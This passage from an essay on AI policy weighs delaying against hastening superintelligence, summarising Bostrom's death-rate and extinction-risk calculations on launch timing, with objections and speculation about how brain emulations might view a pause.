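The most ambitious option would be a human veto, under which nobody could launch a superintelligent AI until humans had voted on it. Emulations might accept the long wait if they also feared the new AI. But if a single city ignored the rule, the others might feel they had to do the same.

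### Delay or speed

The usual argument for delaying superintelligence is that it gives researchers more time to work out how to control it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also worries about cheap hardware, because it brings AI sooner, lets people build it with less understanding, and leaves more computers available for a sudden takeoff.

Waiting also carries risks, such as war or engineered diseases. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei suggests that these may be greater than Bostrom thinks. We can detect about 10^22 stars but see no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. A rogue superintelligence that spread through space would also be visible, so it can't explain why we see no one. If the hard step is still ahead of us, it is probably something other than AI. But it may equally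 well be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, and in that case we can't infer from the lack of visible civilisations whether to hurry.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case for speed from the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. An immediate launch gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

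(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below a third.

Bostrom also calculates how long to delay a launch if safety improves over time, since almost nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. If safety improves quickly, the risk soon becomes acceptable. If it improves very slowly, the small reduction in risk hardly justifies the deaths that occur during the wait. The longest delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate to slow pace.

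He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a capable system but before they fully launch it, because researchers could then study the system itself. He expects very fast progress in safety for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. He shows that testing helps, since developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

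The calculation leaves out a lot. It treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, and few would accept those deaths in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for children does favour waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the AI acceleration described in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

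Introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom stresses that it doesn't settle which timing would be best overall. The paper leaves out future generations, and counting them could reverse its answer. If humanity might otherwise last a million years, a thirty-year delay would take up 0.003% of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay.

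Bostrom's figures also show what people alive today would lose by waiting for emulations before building AI. His model assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, so if emulations were thirty years away, more than half of those people would die before emulations arrived. Even if emulations then made AI perfectly safe, waiting would lengthen lives on average only if launching AI today carried a risk above about 51%.

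A pause within the emulation era would require a far smaller sacrifice. By the same figures, an extra year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% to below 18%. A one-month pause would lead to about five million human deaths but give fast emulations a subjective lifetime to think. They could make great progress during a short pause if safety depended mostly on thought, but their speed would help much less if it depended on lengthy experiments.

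Emulations might weigh a delay differently from humans, though. They could keep backups and wouldn't die of disease, so they would have less reason to hurry towards a cure. They would also lose their jobs to the new AI, and a calendar year's delay would give them another thousand subjective years in charge. As a group they might prefer to wait much longer than elderly humans could, even though each firm would be tempted to launch its AI before its rivals did.
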